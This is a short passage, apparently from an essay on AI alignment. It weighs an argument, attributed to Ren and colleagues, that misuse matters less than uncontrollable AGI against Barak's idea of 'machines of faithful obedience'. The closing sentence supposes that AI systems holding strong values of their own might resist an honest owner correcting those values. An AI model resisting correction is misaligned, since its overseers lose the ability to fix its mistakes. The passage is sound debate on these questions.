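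Ren and colleagues quote an argument that misuse is a distraction, because nobody knows how to control AGI and it would kill everyone no matter who built it. On this view, making models more obedient is worthwhile even if it leads to some extra misuse. The argument weakens as alignment succeeds, because the intentions of the people in control then matter more. Barak wants "machines of faithful obedience" that also have good values but do not substitute their own judgement for the rules. Machines with stronger values of their own might refuse a malicious owner, but they might also resist an honest owner trying to correct a mistake in those values.
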